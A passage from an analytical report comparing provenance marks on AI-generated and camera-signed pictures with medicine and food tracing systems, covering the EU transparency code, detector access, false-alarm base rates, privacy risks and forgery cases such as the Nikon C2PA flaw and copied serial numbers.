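The main advantage of signing is an easier relationship with regulators. The European Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* says signatories will have less administrative work because enforcement will focus on the code. According to the Commission, other companies have to show that their own methods are adequate, and different national authorities will assess them individually. The Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* adds that non-signatories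 may have to compare their methods with the code's and can expect more requests for information.

Companies can't choose individual commitments within a section, but they can withdraw their signature later and give up the benefits. Signing makes sense for a provider that already uses both metadata and a watermark, because it saves legal work and adds little cost. A provider that uses only one of these marks may have to pay for a second. The code probably attracts signatories that would have marked their output anyway, so growth in their number is weak evidence of how much marking the code has caused.

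The total also overstates how many separate businesses decided to sign. Local offices of two advertising networks, McCann and Universal Media, account for 14 of the 219 deployers. Some signatories sell marking or detection tools. The Commission lets them sign although the AI Act's marking duty does not apply to them, and they have a commercial reason to support the code.

Google and Meta signed the code with reservations. Massin, who heads Google's EU government affairs, worries that too many overlapping labels will confuse people and complains about regulatory complexity. Reinisch raises both concerns in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*. Neither mentions any customer asking for marks.

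### Who might insist on a mark

Walmart's demands suggest that tracing mandates succeed when a buyer insists on the tracing mark, but medicines are a partial counterexample. European pharmacists scan most packs even though patients don't ask them to, because the law regulates both ends of the legal supply chain, the manufacturer and the pharmacy.

The American drug system also shows that a buyer's demands may not be enough, because a buyer can only insist on a mark it can read. The law requires pharmacies to refuse packs that arrive without the right documents, but many small pharmacies weren't ready to receive the data electronically.

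Pictures don't all pass through one kind of checkpoint, as medicines do at pharmacies, so willing buyers would matter more for pictures than for medicines. News agencies are the closest equivalent to Walmart. They pay for photographs, their reputation depends on the photographs being real, and they could refuse any without a valid camera signature. They would find it hardest to refuse pictures of major news, where verification matters most. If a passer-by with an ordinary phone had the only picture of an explosion, an agency would probably still want to buy it. The EU list includes Getty Images and several Greek and Lithuanian news publishers, but not Reuters, the Associated Press or Agence France-Presse. This is only weak evidence of their views, because the code is about labelling AI content and does not cover camera signatures.

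Insurers have a more direct financial reason to ask for authenticity marks. Suppose an insurer pays 10,000 claims a year based on photographs, and 1% are fakes that cost it $3,000 each. It loses $300,000 a year. If an app that signs photographs as customers take them costs $100,000 a year and prevents half of these losses, the insurer saves a net $50,000. Honest customers would keep the signature because they want the insurer to pay. One insurance company, a Hungarian member of the Vienna Insurance Group, has signed the EU code as a deployer.

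Courts can influence people who want to use photographs as evidence, even though courts do not buy photographs. If judges gave more weight to a photograph with an intact provenance record, lawyers would tell their clients to keep the original file. Judges could not reasonably reject every photograph that lacks such a record, because most genuine photographs still have no signature.

Advertisers are more likely to care about warning marks, mainly for legal reasons. New York passed a law in 2025 on disclosing "synthetic performers" in advertisements, and California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 1050, in 2026, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The California bill defines these performers as AI-generated people whom viewers would not recognize as any real person. Unlike the New York law, it also covers audio-only advertisements.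 An agency that has to disclose such a performer needs to know whether a picture it bought came from an AI system, so it has a reason to demand that suppliers leave the marks in place.

Dentsu, a global advertising group that signed the EU code in August 2026, says it will work with clients to label "certain" AI content, which it presents as a way to build trust in brands. Some clients may fear that a label will put customers off, and ask for less AI or a less noticeable disclosure. Advertisers provide much of social networks' income, so they could also press the networks to label other people's posts. But they have little influence over someone who generates a hoax picture at home. That person is the AI company's customer and would rather have the picture unmarked.

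## Checking a mark: records, access and false alarms

A news agency or an insurer that requires marked pictures also needs a way to check the marks. Anyone can check signed metadata with free software, but usually only a company's own software can read its watermark. A medicine pack's serial number proves nothing until someone compares it with a record kept elsewhere.

### Who holds the record

In the American food and drug systems, each firm keeps records of its own purchases and sales. A presentation by NABP, the association of American pharmacy boards, estimates that the law covers about 4.5 billion packs of medicine a year and that each changes hands about twice. The seller and the buyer both record every sale, which makes 16 to 20 billion records a year. Firms must keep them for six years, so there will eventually be about 100 billion, spread across every manufacturer, wholesaler and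 pharmacy in the country.

This suits firms that want to keep their business private, because a wholesaler's sales records show who its customers are and how much they buy. The EU's medicines database lists no sales, but its scans can show which medicines pharmacies dispense and when. According to the European Commission, the industry groups that run it have sometimes clashed over how its information is used. ABDA's *securPharm* (2026) describes how Germany keeps the manufacturers' database separate from the pharmacies'. The pharmacies' server anonymizes each query before passing it on. The metadata on a picture gives away very little about an AI provider's business, and the provider most wants to keep secret how its watermark works.

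Shared databases are more vulnerable to outages than separate ones. PTA in Love's *securPharm funktioniert nicht*, a report on a German trade site for pharmacy assistants, describes a day when the manufacturers' database went down and pharmacies could not check packs for falsification. DeutschesApothekenPortal's *securPharm FAQ* tells pharmacists to write down the product code and serial number during an outage, or photograph the bar code, and decommission the pack later. The German system handles about 50 million transactions a week, so a day-long outage affects about seven million of them. In the United States, if one manufacturer's database fails, pharmacies can still check other manufacturers' products.

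Signed metadata can be checked without a connection to the provider. A watermark check usually stops working when the provider's detector does, and the detector could disappear for good if the provider goes out of business. Bontcheva and colleagues anticipated this in the EU's code of practice. A company that replaces its detector must make sure the new one can read old marks, and one that shuts its detector down without a replacement must give it to regulators, though the public would still lose access.

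Officials get the most from the EU medicines database. *Medicine Shortages*, a proposal to use the database to monitor supplies, lists the purposes for which national authorities may use it, including investigations of falsified medicines, reimbursement and research on drug safety. In the European Commission's survey, all 19 authorities that answered used it for investigations, but only four used it for reimbursement. American officials have to ask individual firms for information. The EU's AI regulators can use signatories' detectors without limit and request their compliance documents, but they have no list of generated pictures to search. To find out who requested a picture, they would need the company's account records.

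### Asking the manufacturer

When an American pharmacy returns a pack of medicine, the wholesaler must verify the pack's number before reselling it. The wholesaler could check the number against its own files if manufacturers sent it the number of every pack it bought. The Healthcare Distribution Alliance (HDA), which represents drug wholesalers, considered this method among others, according to its *Verification Router Service Operational Guidance* (2019). HDA's working group saw value in the method but concluded that firms could not adopt it widely by the 2019 deadline. The group chose instead to send each verification request to the manufacturer through the Verification Router Service.

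HDA's *Policies for Control and Maintenance of Lookup Directory Records* (2026) explains how a query travels:

1. The wholesaler scans the pack, and its software passes the contents of the bar code to a router.
2. The router looks up the product code in a directory, which contains the connection details for the manufacturer's database.
3. The router sends the query to that database.
4. The database compares the pack's details with the manufacturer's records and replies at once whether the manufacturer assigned that number. The reply can also include a warning that the pack has expired or is under recall.

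The manufacturer keeps its data, and the wholesaler does not need a separate connection to every manufacturer. However, the directory has to be accurate. Several companies run routers, each with its own copy of the directory, and they should refresh these copies at least once a day. If a manufacturer switches from one of these companies to another and the old one does not remove its entry, two directories can list different databases for the same product.

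If the old company stops responding, HDA sends it three warnings and waits ten business days after each before asking a board to consider removing the entry. An outdated entry can therefore remain for six weeks or more. If the manufacturer has not arranged a new entry by then, queries about its genuine packs may return a "not found" error.

The router companies also control who can use the service. Under the 2019 guidance, they must check at least monthly that a wholesaler has a valid licence, but a licence from a single state is enough. They do not have to audit one another, and they rely on each company's public statement that it follows the rules. Patients cannot use the service.

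Even with a perfect directory, all 101 packs in the earlier example of a copied number would pass.

### Finding the right detector

A router can use a medicine's product code to determine where to send a query. Someone checking an unlabelled picture has no similar code to show which company's detector to use. The picture may contain a watermark from any of dozens of companies, and each company's detector may recognize only its own.

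Signatories of the EU code have until February 2, 2027 to make their detectors work together. Bontcheva and colleagues give them three main options, and also accept anything that works comparably well:

- **A shared query method.** Detectors accept questions in a standard format, so that one tool can send a picture to several companies and interpret the replies.
- **A public signpost.** The content carries an extra mark that anyone can read and that indicates which detector to use.
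- **A joint detector.** A group of companies offers one detector for all their marks, and any other signatory can join.

The signpost does the job of the product code on a medicine pack. Without one, a tool that uses a shared query method may have to try every detector. If there were 100 detectors, a platform that checks a million pictures a day would have to send 100 million queries a day. If each detector wrongly recognized one unmarked picture in 10,000, about one unmarked picture in 100 would match at least one of them. The real number of detectors should be smaller, because several companies already share Google's watermark. Under the code, companies that use the query method should also avoid unnecessary traffic where a tool could read a signpost instead.

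A signpost can get lost like any other mark, and the tool then has to try every detector. The code requires that anything companies add not weaken their existing watermarks. A joint detector removes the need to try each participating company's detector separately, but those companies have to share confidential technical information or find a way to protect it. Since each signatory can choose its own option, users could still have several tools after the February deadline.

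### False alerts in European pharmacies

Since 2019 the EU medicines system has shown how much trouble ordinary errors can cause in a checking system. Each rate below is the share of scans that raised an alert.

| Date | Area | Alert rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the system, 2019 | EU system | About 6% |
| July 2019 | EU system | About 3%, counting only false alerts |
| March 2024 | Seven countries or territories with high rates | 0.16% to 1.17% |
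| 2025 | Finland | About 0.01% |
| December 2025 | EU system | 0.08% |

The earliest figure comes from GMP Publishing's *FMD alerts in 2020*, which gives two main causes. Some manufacturers had not uploaded all their serial numbers, and pharmacies' own systems had problems. If a genuine pack's number is missing from the database, a scan can't distinguish the pack from a fake with an invented number.

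The European Medicines Verification Organisation (EMVO), which runs the central hub, reported that 40% of manufacturers and 25% of pharmacies, wholesalers and other users had still not connected by July 2019. GMP Compliance's *Track & Trace* notes that some of those manufacturers may not have made any packs since the rules took effect, so the 40% probably overstates the problem. EMVO attributed false alerts partly to incorrect uploads, badly configured scanners, outdated software and staff mistakes.

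Brennan (2019) reported in *40% of Manufacturers Fail to Connect to EU Medicines Verification System* that EMVO wanted the rate of false alerts cut at least 100-fold. Until the rate settled below 0.05%, EMVO wanted pharmacists to keep dispensing packs that raised false alerts, because withholding them could leave up to 2,000 products in short supply. This kept medicines available, but pharmacists might dispense a fake despite an alert.

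Queirós reports that the rate has since fallen, with a drop of 56% between January 2023 and December 2025, although the latest figure is still above EMVO's target. The system handles about 14 billion transactions a year, so an alert rate of 0.08% would mean about 11 million alerts. The European Medicines Agency's count of 11 confirmed cases in about five years is incomplete, but the great majority of alerts must still be false.

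Finland makes about 450,000 checks on a typical weekday and gets about 45 alerts, few enough to investigate individually. Fimvo (2026), the national verification body, credits this low rate to careful work throughout the supply chain. In *Alerts returned by the Medicines Verification System*, it tells pharmacists to investigate every alert before dispensing the pack.

False alerts have made the check less reliable. Some pharmacists told the European Commission's researchers that they skip the scan because alerts delay them and annoy patients, but a fake raises no alert unless it is scanned. Belgium inspects pharmacies that cause too many alerts, according to minutes of a European Commission expert group. Inspections make sense if a badly configured scanner is causing the alerts, but they also give pharmacies another reason not to scan.

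### Ten fakes in a million packs

Suppose pharmacists scan a million packs, ten of which are fake, and all ten fakes raise an alert. If 0.1% of the genuine packs also raise one, pharmacists will see about 1,000 false alerts and ten real ones. Only one alert in 101 will be for a fake, even though the system classifies 99.9% of packs correctly.

| Genuine packs flagged | False alerts | Real alerts | Chance that an alert is real |
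|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30,000 | 10 | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 10 | 9% |

False alerts outnumber real ones because genuine packs are far more common than fakes. If some of the fakes carry copied numbers that are still active, fewer than ten will raise an alert, and an alert will be even less likely to indicate a fake.

The alert is still valuable because it raises the chance that a pack is fake about 1,000-fold, from one in 100,000 to one in 101. That is enough to justify setting the pack aside and making a few enquiries, but not accusing the wholesaler.

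Those enquiries can be quick because many false alerts share a cause. If 900 of the 1,000 come from one lot whose numbers a manufacturer forgot to upload, it can upload the missing numbers and pharmacists can scan the packs again. A fake with an invented number will still fail. That leaves about 100 false alerts and ten real ones, the same odds as in the bottom row of the table.

### The same sum for AI text

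A genuine medicine pack triggers a false alarm when its mark fails to match a record. An AI detector raises one when the wording of an unmarked text happens to resemble a mark, and this kind of error usually has no cause that anyone can find and correct.

OpenAI has published test results for textGrain, the watermark it puts in ChatGPT's text in the EU. It translated 500 English prompts into the other 23 official EU languages and measured how often its detector recognized the resulting texts. With the detector set to flag 1% of unmarked texts by mistake, it found the watermark in 69.0% of the Spanish texts but only 42.2% of the Romanian ones. OpenAI says it can strengthen the mark in languages with low detection rates.

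Suppose a publisher runs 10,000 Spanish texts through this detector. The result depends heavily on how many of them came from ChatGPT.

| Share from ChatGPT | Marked texts found | Unmarked texts flagged | Chance that a flagged text is from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 690 | 90 | 88% |
| 1% | 69 | 99 | 41% |
| 0.1% | 7 | 100 | 6% |

For Romanian, the middle row would give 42 marked texts and 99 false alarms, so a flagged text would have a 30% chance of being marked. AI-written text is far more common than fake medicine, so a text detector may often have a more favorable base rate than a pharmacist's scanner. But a person who wrote one of the 99 wrongly flagged texts has no easy way to prove they wrote it. An AI company can look up a text the way a manufacturer looks up a serial number only if it has kept a log of its output.

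False alarms can be much rarer with picture watermarks. At the chance-match rate of one in 3.2 million calculated earlier, a platform checking 100 million unmarked pictures a day would wrongly label about 30 of them.

A correct result can also mislead. OpenAI says its signals do not show how much of the content its tools generated or edited, so a flagged picture could be a real photograph that someone retouched in ChatGPT.

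### What the public checkers find

OpenAI's public page checks images for signed metadata and a watermark, audio for a watermark, and PDFs for signed metadata. Developers can build the same check into their own software for free, up to a limit. News organizations and fact-checkers can apply for a higher limit, but OpenAI currently excludes commercial fraud prevention, so an insurer with many claims to check would not qualify.

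According to Anthropic's *Check if files were made with Claude*, the company's checker for files from its Claude models runs in the user's browser, so the file never leaves the user's device. The checker reads only the signed metadata, which shows whether Claude helped to produce the file but not whether Claude created the content inside. Any other C2PA reader should find the same metadata, since C2PA is an open standard.

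Neither public page checks text. OpenAI accepts applications for its text detector from research and academic institutions, and Anthropic offers one in a private preview for eligible organizations. The code requires companies to give access to experts with a legitimate need, including journalists, fact-checkers and the police, but OpenAI's published criteria are narrower. The code also gives these groups unlimited free checks, while OpenAI does not guarantee that it will approve a newsroom's application for a higher limit.

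OpenAI's page may find no signal for several innocent reasons. The file may be older than OpenAI's marks or come from a product that doesn't add them. Someone may have converted it to another format and lost the metadata, or edited it until the watermark became unreadable. An audio clip may be too short. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, adds that the result doesn't rule out that another company's AI made the file.

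Suppose an editor checks 1,000 pictures, of which 300 are AI-generated, 100 of them by OpenAI. The tool finds 60 of OpenAI's pictures and no signal in the other 940, which include 40 from OpenAI and 200 from other companies. About 26% of those 940 are therefore AI-generated, compared with 30% before the check, so the editor has learned almost nothing about any of them. A joint detector that found 60% of every company's pictures would leave 120 AI-generated pictures among 820, or about 15%. That is still far too many for the editor to treat a picture with no signal as a photograph.

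### Who should be able to check

With an open detector, users can check a file without sending it to anyone or paying for each query, and the detector will keep working if the provider's servers fail. Outside researchers can also measure how often the detector is wrong.

Letting the public check signed metadata carries little risk, because the public key cannot create a signature. Watermarks usually have no separate key for checking. OpenAI's text detector, for example, uses the same secret key as the system that adds the mark, so publishing the key would reveal the mark's pattern. A company can keep the key on its own servers and let the public send queries, but unlimited queries would let an attacker test attempts to remove or imitate the mark.

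The code asks companies to control access to a detector where uncontrolled use could weaken the mark, and suggests limiting the rate of queries. OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source. This doesn't have to expose OpenAI's own marks, as long as the key stays secret.

Medicine databases avoid much of this problem by admitting only known users. Queirós reports that the EU system has more than 145,000. A similar rule for pictures would prevent most people who see a picture from checking it. The code instead requires a public detector for any content the public may see, so anonymous attackers can use the detector too.

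### What a mark can reveal about a person

A record of a picture's origin can also reveal who made it. WITNESS, a human rights organization that works with video, warns in its report *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* that provenance systems could increase surveillance if they lack safeguards. The report's seven scenarios cover dangers such as identity disclosure and behavioral profiling. An earlier WITNESS presentation, *Harms modelling in the C2PA*, gives the example of an activist who accidentally leaves a location in the metadata and becomes a target.

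A government could also require people to identify themselves in the metadata before they publish. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes the WITNESS report's view that the more likely near-term danger may be a well-intentioned regulator making C2PA credentials compulsory. AI marks reveal less. OpenAI and Anthropic both say theirs contain no information about the user. The danger is greater for authenticity marks, because a photographer's signature is useful when it ties the picture to a credible source.

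*Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes a photographer who documents human rights abuses and wants to show an affiliation with a news agency without giving a name. The agency may not want to be able to identify the photographer either, since a court or government could then force it to. If the photographer signs every picture with the same personal key, anyone can see that the pictures have one author, and anyone who links one picture to the photographer can link them all. Group signatures prove that some member of a group signed without showing which one. But if nobody can identify the signer, the agency cannot find a member who signs a fake.

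California's 2025 law, AB 853, tries to separate the two kinds of information. It defines "personal provenance data" as data that contains personal information, or unique details of a device or service that someone could reasonably link to a particular user. "System provenance data" describes the type of device or service, or the content's authenticity, and cannot reasonably be linked to a user. A phone's model would normally be system data, while its serial number would be personal. Large platforms have to show only the system data.

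The 2025 text of California's law, before AB 2713 revised platforms' duties, left a gap in its protection of photographers. It excluded anything inside a digital signature from its definition of personal data, and it barred platforms from knowingly removing standard digital signatures where keeping them was technically feasible. A signature containing a photographer's name would therefore not count as personal data, and a platform that removed it to protect the photographer could break the law.

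The EU code tells AI companies to keep sensitive information out of the required metadata. If a user asks to include a name, the code encourages the company to store it separately from the AI label, which should make it easier to remove one and keep the other. Companies that log their output must respect the protection of journalists' sources.

People who check files need privacy too. A reporter who uploads a leaked photograph to a detector shows the company that runs it what the newspaper is working on, and a tool that queries 100 detectors could show 100 companies. Under the code, a company must delete the file immediately after the check and may not use it for unrelated purposes, though it may keep limited traffic logs for security. The code also encourages detectors that need only a derivative of the file that doesn't reveal to the company what the picture shows.

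## Forged and copied marks

Even a detector that works perfectly can mislead, because a valid mark can end up on something false. This happens with goods in three ways. A seller can invent a history for real goods, a counterfeiter can copy a genuine mark onto fakes, or a supplier that buyers trust can vouch for a false description. Official records include a case of each from food or medicine, and routine checks of the marks exposed only one of them.

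### Real medicine with false papers

In January 2022, the American drug maker Gilead (2022) announced that distributors had sold pharmacies 85,247 bottles labelled as its HIV medicines, with counterfeit supply documents. Many of the bottles had started out genuine. Suppliers bought them from patients, who were often poor and homeless, and then invented a chain of sales to hide where the bottles came from.

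One of the wholesalers, Safe Chain Solutions, paid more than $92.8 million for over 28,000 bottles between April 2020 and September 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Sentenced* (2026). A court sentenced two of its owners to 18 and 20 years in prison.

Some bottles held the wrong pills, so patients noticed the problem before anything in the paperwork looked wrong. One bottle contained the painkiller Tylenol, according to BioSpace's *Gilead Alleges $250 Million of Counterfeit HIV Drugs Were Sold*. Another patient unknowingly took an antipsychotic and lost consciousness for 24 hours. Pharmacies reported wrong drugs at least a dozen times, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Convicted* (2025). If the suppliers had resold only untouched bottles, the scheme might have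 lasted much longer.

The records became useful once Gilead had a reason to compare them. Gilead (2021) told a court that it makes its first sale only to distributors it has authorized, so any document that showed a different first buyer had to be false. Other documents named an authorized distributor, AmerisourceBergen, but its sales data showed that the bottles had never passed through its facilities. An invented delivery of cucumbers would likewise come to light only after someone had a reason to compare the records.

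One of Safe Chain's suppliers gave it a fraudulent licence, which Safe Chain could have checked earlier against the FDA's public database of licences that wholesalers report. Its written procedures included a link to the database, according to the FDA's warning letter, *Safe Chain Solutions, LLC* (2023). The letter adds that physically examining one lot, whose original seals had been replaced, might have kept that lot off the market.

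The European system would have been well suited to catching this fraud, because European pharmacists decommission a pack's number when they dispense it, so a bottle bought back from a patient would fail its second scan. In the United States, the bottle's number would still match the manufacturer's records. American sellers also no longer have to pass on the transaction history, which is where Gilead found the false first sales.

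In 2023 a federal judge ruled that genuine medicines with a falsified history are counterfeit, according to *Gilead wins ruling in battle against alleged counterfeiters in HIV drug case* (Buntz, 2023). The ruling makes sense because a pharmacist who doesn't know where a bottle has been can't know how it was stored or whether anyone opened it.

### Used numbers on fake pens

Falsified Ozempic pens found at wholesalers in the EU and the UK in 2023 had German packaging and carried batch numbers, bar codes and serial numbers from genuine packs, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2023). When someone scanned the packs, the system showed the numbers as inactive. The agency had no evidence that any legal pharmacy had dispensed the pens.

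The tracing system worked here partly because the counterfeiters used inactive numbers, which usually come from packs that have already been through a pharmacy. If they had copied numbers from packs still for sale, one fake per number could have passed.

Two British wholesalers had bought the pens from legitimate suppliers in Austria and Germany before the alert, according to the UK regulator (MHRA, 2023). Authorities in those two countries found that the wholesalers involved there had not followed required procedures, including security measures.

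The scan could not show what was in the pens. *OMCL confirms falsification of Ozempic® batches*, from EDQM, the European body that coordinates official medicines laboratories, reports that chemical tests found insulin glulisine instead of Ozempic's active ingredient. Insulin glulisine acts fast and can cause dangerously low blood sugar in someone who doesn't know they are taking it.

### Horse labelled as beef

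In January 2013, Ireland's food safety authority reported that a beef burger from the supermarket chain Tesco contained 29% horse DNA. The same survey found horse DNA in 10 of 27 beef burger products, according to FoodIngredientsFirst's *Irish Food Safety Authority Finds Horse DNA in Beef Burgers* (2013). By March the scandal had affected 26 of the EU's 27 member states.

The Irish parliament's *Interim Report on Equine DNA-Mislabelling of Processed Meat* (2013) includes the agriculture minister's account of the investigation. The horse DNA was in frozen beef products labelled as Polish. Investigators found no evidence that the two Irish processors, Silvercrest and Rangeland, had deliberately bought horsemeat or tampered with deliveries, but they had concerns about traders and intermediaries abroad. If the meat was already mislabelled when it arrived, even perfect records at the processors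 would not have revealed the fraud.

The minister said the authority had no tip-off. But a member of parliament said that QK Meats, an Irish firm, had found horse DNA in a Polish delivery in June 2012, more than six months earlier. The minister accused the company of knowingly withholding information and wanted a legal duty to report such findings. He concluded that official controls must cover authenticity as well as safety.

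The EU then tested beef products across Europe. Official laboratories found horse DNA in 193 of 4,144 samples, or 4.66%, according to the European Commission. In 2014 they found it in 16 of 2,622, or 0.61%. The drop suggests that testing and publicity discouraged the fraud, although other changes in the trade could have contributed. Food companies' own tests in 2013 were positive less often than the official ones (1.38%), perhaps because the companies chose different products.

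DNA tests were practical for finding this fraud because it was common. At a rate of 4.66%, inspectors need only 63 random samples for a 95% chance of finding at least one positive, compared with about 300,000 for the rare fake medicine in the earlier example.

### What a forger can copy

Counterfeiters copied Ozempic serial numbers onto fake pens, which worked because a serial number has no connection to the liquid inside. Signed metadata prevents this kind of copying. A C2PA signature is valid for only one picture, so a forger cannot move it from a real photograph to a generated one.

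Signing does much less against the other two frauds. A signed photograph of a 2019 flood can circulate with a caption saying that it shows this morning's flood. The signature remains valid because the caption is outside the file, and only readers who check the signed date would discover the lie. A trusted device may also sign a picture of something that never happened, in which case the signed content itself is false.

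### Who vouches for a camera

Anyone can create a key and sign a file with it, so software that checks signatures needs a way to decide which signers to trust. Under C2PA, an outside certificate authority vets a signer and issues it a certificate. The C2PA Trust List names the authorities whose certificates the software should accept. A conformance program checks that a product follows the standard and protects its signatures against manipulation.

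American drug wholesalers need a licence from a public authority, but private organisations control most of the C2PA chain. Katz points out that companies such as Adobe build signing tools, set the conformance rules and decide which signers are trustworthy. He suggests that libraries, archives and museums could act as independent custodians. However, they would have to hire people who can find flaws in a camera's software.

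If a signer turns out to be unreliable, the issuer can revoke its certificate, and software should then stop accepting it. The revocation usually comes later than the picture, so the file cannot record it, and the checker has to look up the certificate's current status. This removes part of signed metadata's advantage over watermarks, namely that a viewer can check it offline.

### The pug in the cockpit

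Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera on August 27, 2025. Eight days later, Nikon confirmed a flaw and suspended the service. The photographer Adam Horshack had found a way to make the camera sign a picture it had not taken. He later got it to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane, and checking tools accepted the signature.

About two weeks after confirming the flaw, Nikon told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The flaw had been there since the launch, so Nikon could not pick a date before which all signatures were safe, and honest photographers lost their proof too. Similarly, a food firm that cannot tell its lots apart has to recall all of them.

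The pug picture still passed after the certificates were revoked, because the available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates unless the user told them to. When Horshack turned that check on, his forged pictures failed. Nikon could not change the default because other people maintain the tools. Horshack asked the developers of one tool to change it. Safe Chain's supplier had a similar advantage, since the licence database could protect only buyers who checked it.

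Nikon's service had still not returned by December 2, 2026, according to Stout, in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*.

### A signature from a Pixel phone

In August 2026 the security researcher David Buchanan published a generated image with a valid credential from Google's Pixel Camera app. Checking software identified it as an unedited photograph. Buchanan chose the app because it has the highest security rating that C2PA's conformance program currently defines. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) explains that the phone's secret key never left its secure chip, but a compromised phone could make the chip sign a picture that the camera had not taken.

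Buchanan also posted a video that YouTube labelled "Captured with a camera", although it wasn't. Google removed the label from that video, apparently by hand, and Buchanan linked to another video.

Updates can repair software flaws of this kind. Buchanan argues that hardware weaknesses in phones already sold cannot realistically be repaired, and that governments or phone-forensics companies could stockpile secret methods of their own. He may be too pessimistic about phones in general, because his original hardware method stopped working on a Samsung phone after a security update, though it still worked on Pixels when he wrote.

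A compromised phone is more useful to a forger than a copied serial number. In the European medicines system, a copied number gets at most one fake past pharmacists who scan every pack. A compromised Pixel phone can sign a new picture every few seconds until someone revokes its certificate. Google would first have to find out which phone signed the fakes, and the forger could then buy another. Revoking every Pixel's certificate, as Nikon did with its camera, would leave a huge number of genuine photographs without valid proof of their origin.

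### Forged watermarks

A watermark can be copied to another picture in a way that a signature can't, because a detector looks for a pattern without checking whether it belongs to that picture. Young and colleagues' reversal attack, which makes a real photograph look AI-generated, depends on this. A forger might also copy a watermark to make an AI company look responsible for something harmful.

Older forgery methods needed many marked samples. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) describes a method that forges or removes a watermark using one marked picture and no knowledge of how the watermark works. Limiting public access to a detector therefore does not rule out forgery, because anyone who sees a company's pictures has a sample.

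Researchers have tested several defences:

- *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) switches at random between several secret keys, so that a forger who studies many outputs sees a mixture of patterns. It reduced successful forgeries for all four versions of the green-token text watermark that the researchers tested.
- *SemBind* (2026) ties the watermark to what the picture shows. A mark taken from a picture of a cat should then fail on a picture of a riot.
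- *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) looks for traces of the forgery itself. A forger without access to the company's model has to work with a substitute, and the mismatch leaves distortions that software can recognize.

Using several keys means missing more real marks, because each key needs a stricter test. The experiments allowed a false-alarm rate of 1% across all keys together, so with four keys, each could wrongly match only about one unmarked text in 400. A forger can also adapt once a defence is public, so success against known attacks is only moderately reassuring.

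Someone who wants to pass off a real photograph as AI-generated may not need to forge a watermark, because retouching the photograph with an AI service can add a genuine one.

### Cameras that sign by default

The case for signing real photographs is older than generative AI. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that WITNESS and a partner organization began building tools for trustworthy photographs and video about 15 years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as fake. An authenticity mark can help someone whose real footage is dismissed this way, but a warning mark on AI output can't.

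Organizations that fear impersonation have a similar motive. In October 2026, the UK government began a trial attaching Content Credentials to some of its material, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials* (2026).

In September 2026, Apple announced Reference Image, a signing feature for the iPhone 18 Pro. Leica builds signing into several cameras, and Canon launched a system for news organizations in May. On December 2, Sony opened its system, previously reserved for news organizations, to individual photographers with a compatible camera and a $24.99-a-year licence.

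California's 2028 rule for new cameras, phones and voice recorders will make signing much more common. These devices must embed, by default, a hidden disclosure containing the manufacturer, the device's name and version, and the time and date, according to the text published by the California Legislature. An optional licence like Sony's would probably not satisfy this. Manufacturers have to comply only as far as technically feasible and consistent with widely adopted standards. The rule sets no security level and does not require the disclosure to include whether the camera was pointing at a real scene.

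Old devices will remain in use for years. If every phone sold from 2028 signed its pictures, and people replaced a random quarter of all phones each year, it would take until 2038 for 19 in 20 phones to sign. In the example at the start, a missing signature would then multiply the odds of a fake by 20, assuming every picture keeps its signature on the way to the viewer.

### Photographing a screen

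The simplest way to get a camera signature on a fake is to display the generated picture on a good screen and photograph it, which requires no technical skill. The signature is accurate, since the camera did capture that image at that time. Revoking the camera's signing credentials would not solve the problem, because the camera worked correctly.

Sony's cameras record depth information when they capture an image, which can show whether the subject was three-dimensional or flat. Stout notes that the system cannot always reach a decision. A flat subject may also be legitimate, since people photograph documents, paintings and posters. Voice recorders have a similar problem, because someone can play a synthetic voice through a loudspeaker, and a depth check does not work on sound.

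A signature's value as evidence is the share of real pictures that carry one divided by the share of fakes that do. The following figures are invented and assume that half of real photographs reach viewers with a valid signature, that the depth check catches 95% of photographed screens, and that it is inconclusive for a fifth of real scenes.

| Who made the fakes | Real pictures that pass | Fakes that pass | A pass multiplies the odds that a picture is real by |
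|---|---|---|---|
| Casual hoaxers, who rarely bother with a signature | 50% | 0.1% | 500 |
| Determined forgers, half of whose fakes are photographs of a screen | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| The same forgers, facing a depth check | 40% | 2.5% | 16 |

A signature is therefore strong protection against forgers who don't try to obtain one, but it may be worthless against those who do. The depth check restores some of its value but leaves some honest photographers without a result. An insurer that mostly faces small, opportunistic frauds would gain a lot from signatures even without a depth check. An editor checking a signed picture the day before an election should assume that a forger would have tried to get a signature.

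On balance, signing real captures seems worthwhile, provided that checking tools don't overstate the result. The label "Captured with a camera" describes the device used, but viewers may think it means that what the photo shows is true. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* states that its reports do not verify "whether what the photo is claimed to show is true", and a photo of a staged scene would pass all of its tests.

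### A million legitimate copies

Decommissioning works for medicines because only one box should carry each number. But if a photographer signed a picture of a flood and a million people received it, the first person to check it under the pharmacy rule would use up the signature. The other 999,999 would get an alert about a genuine picture.

Giving each copy its own number would not help, because anyone who forwards a copy also forwards its number, and opening a forwarded copy is not suspicious.

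The method can still work where a picture has only one legitimate use. For example, a photograph of a dented car door should support only one insurance claim. If an insurer stores a fingerprint of the pictures from each claim it has paid, a match with a picture in a new claim is a good reason to investigate. This would catch a customer who reuses a picture, but not one who generates a new picture for each claim.

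Another possible way to detect forgeries is to look for signatures that a single camera could not have made, such as one in Lisbon and another in Oslo ten minutes later. But this would require a central record of where each camera had been, which is the kind of surveillance that worries WITNESS. A forger who controls the device might also be able to invent plausible times and places.

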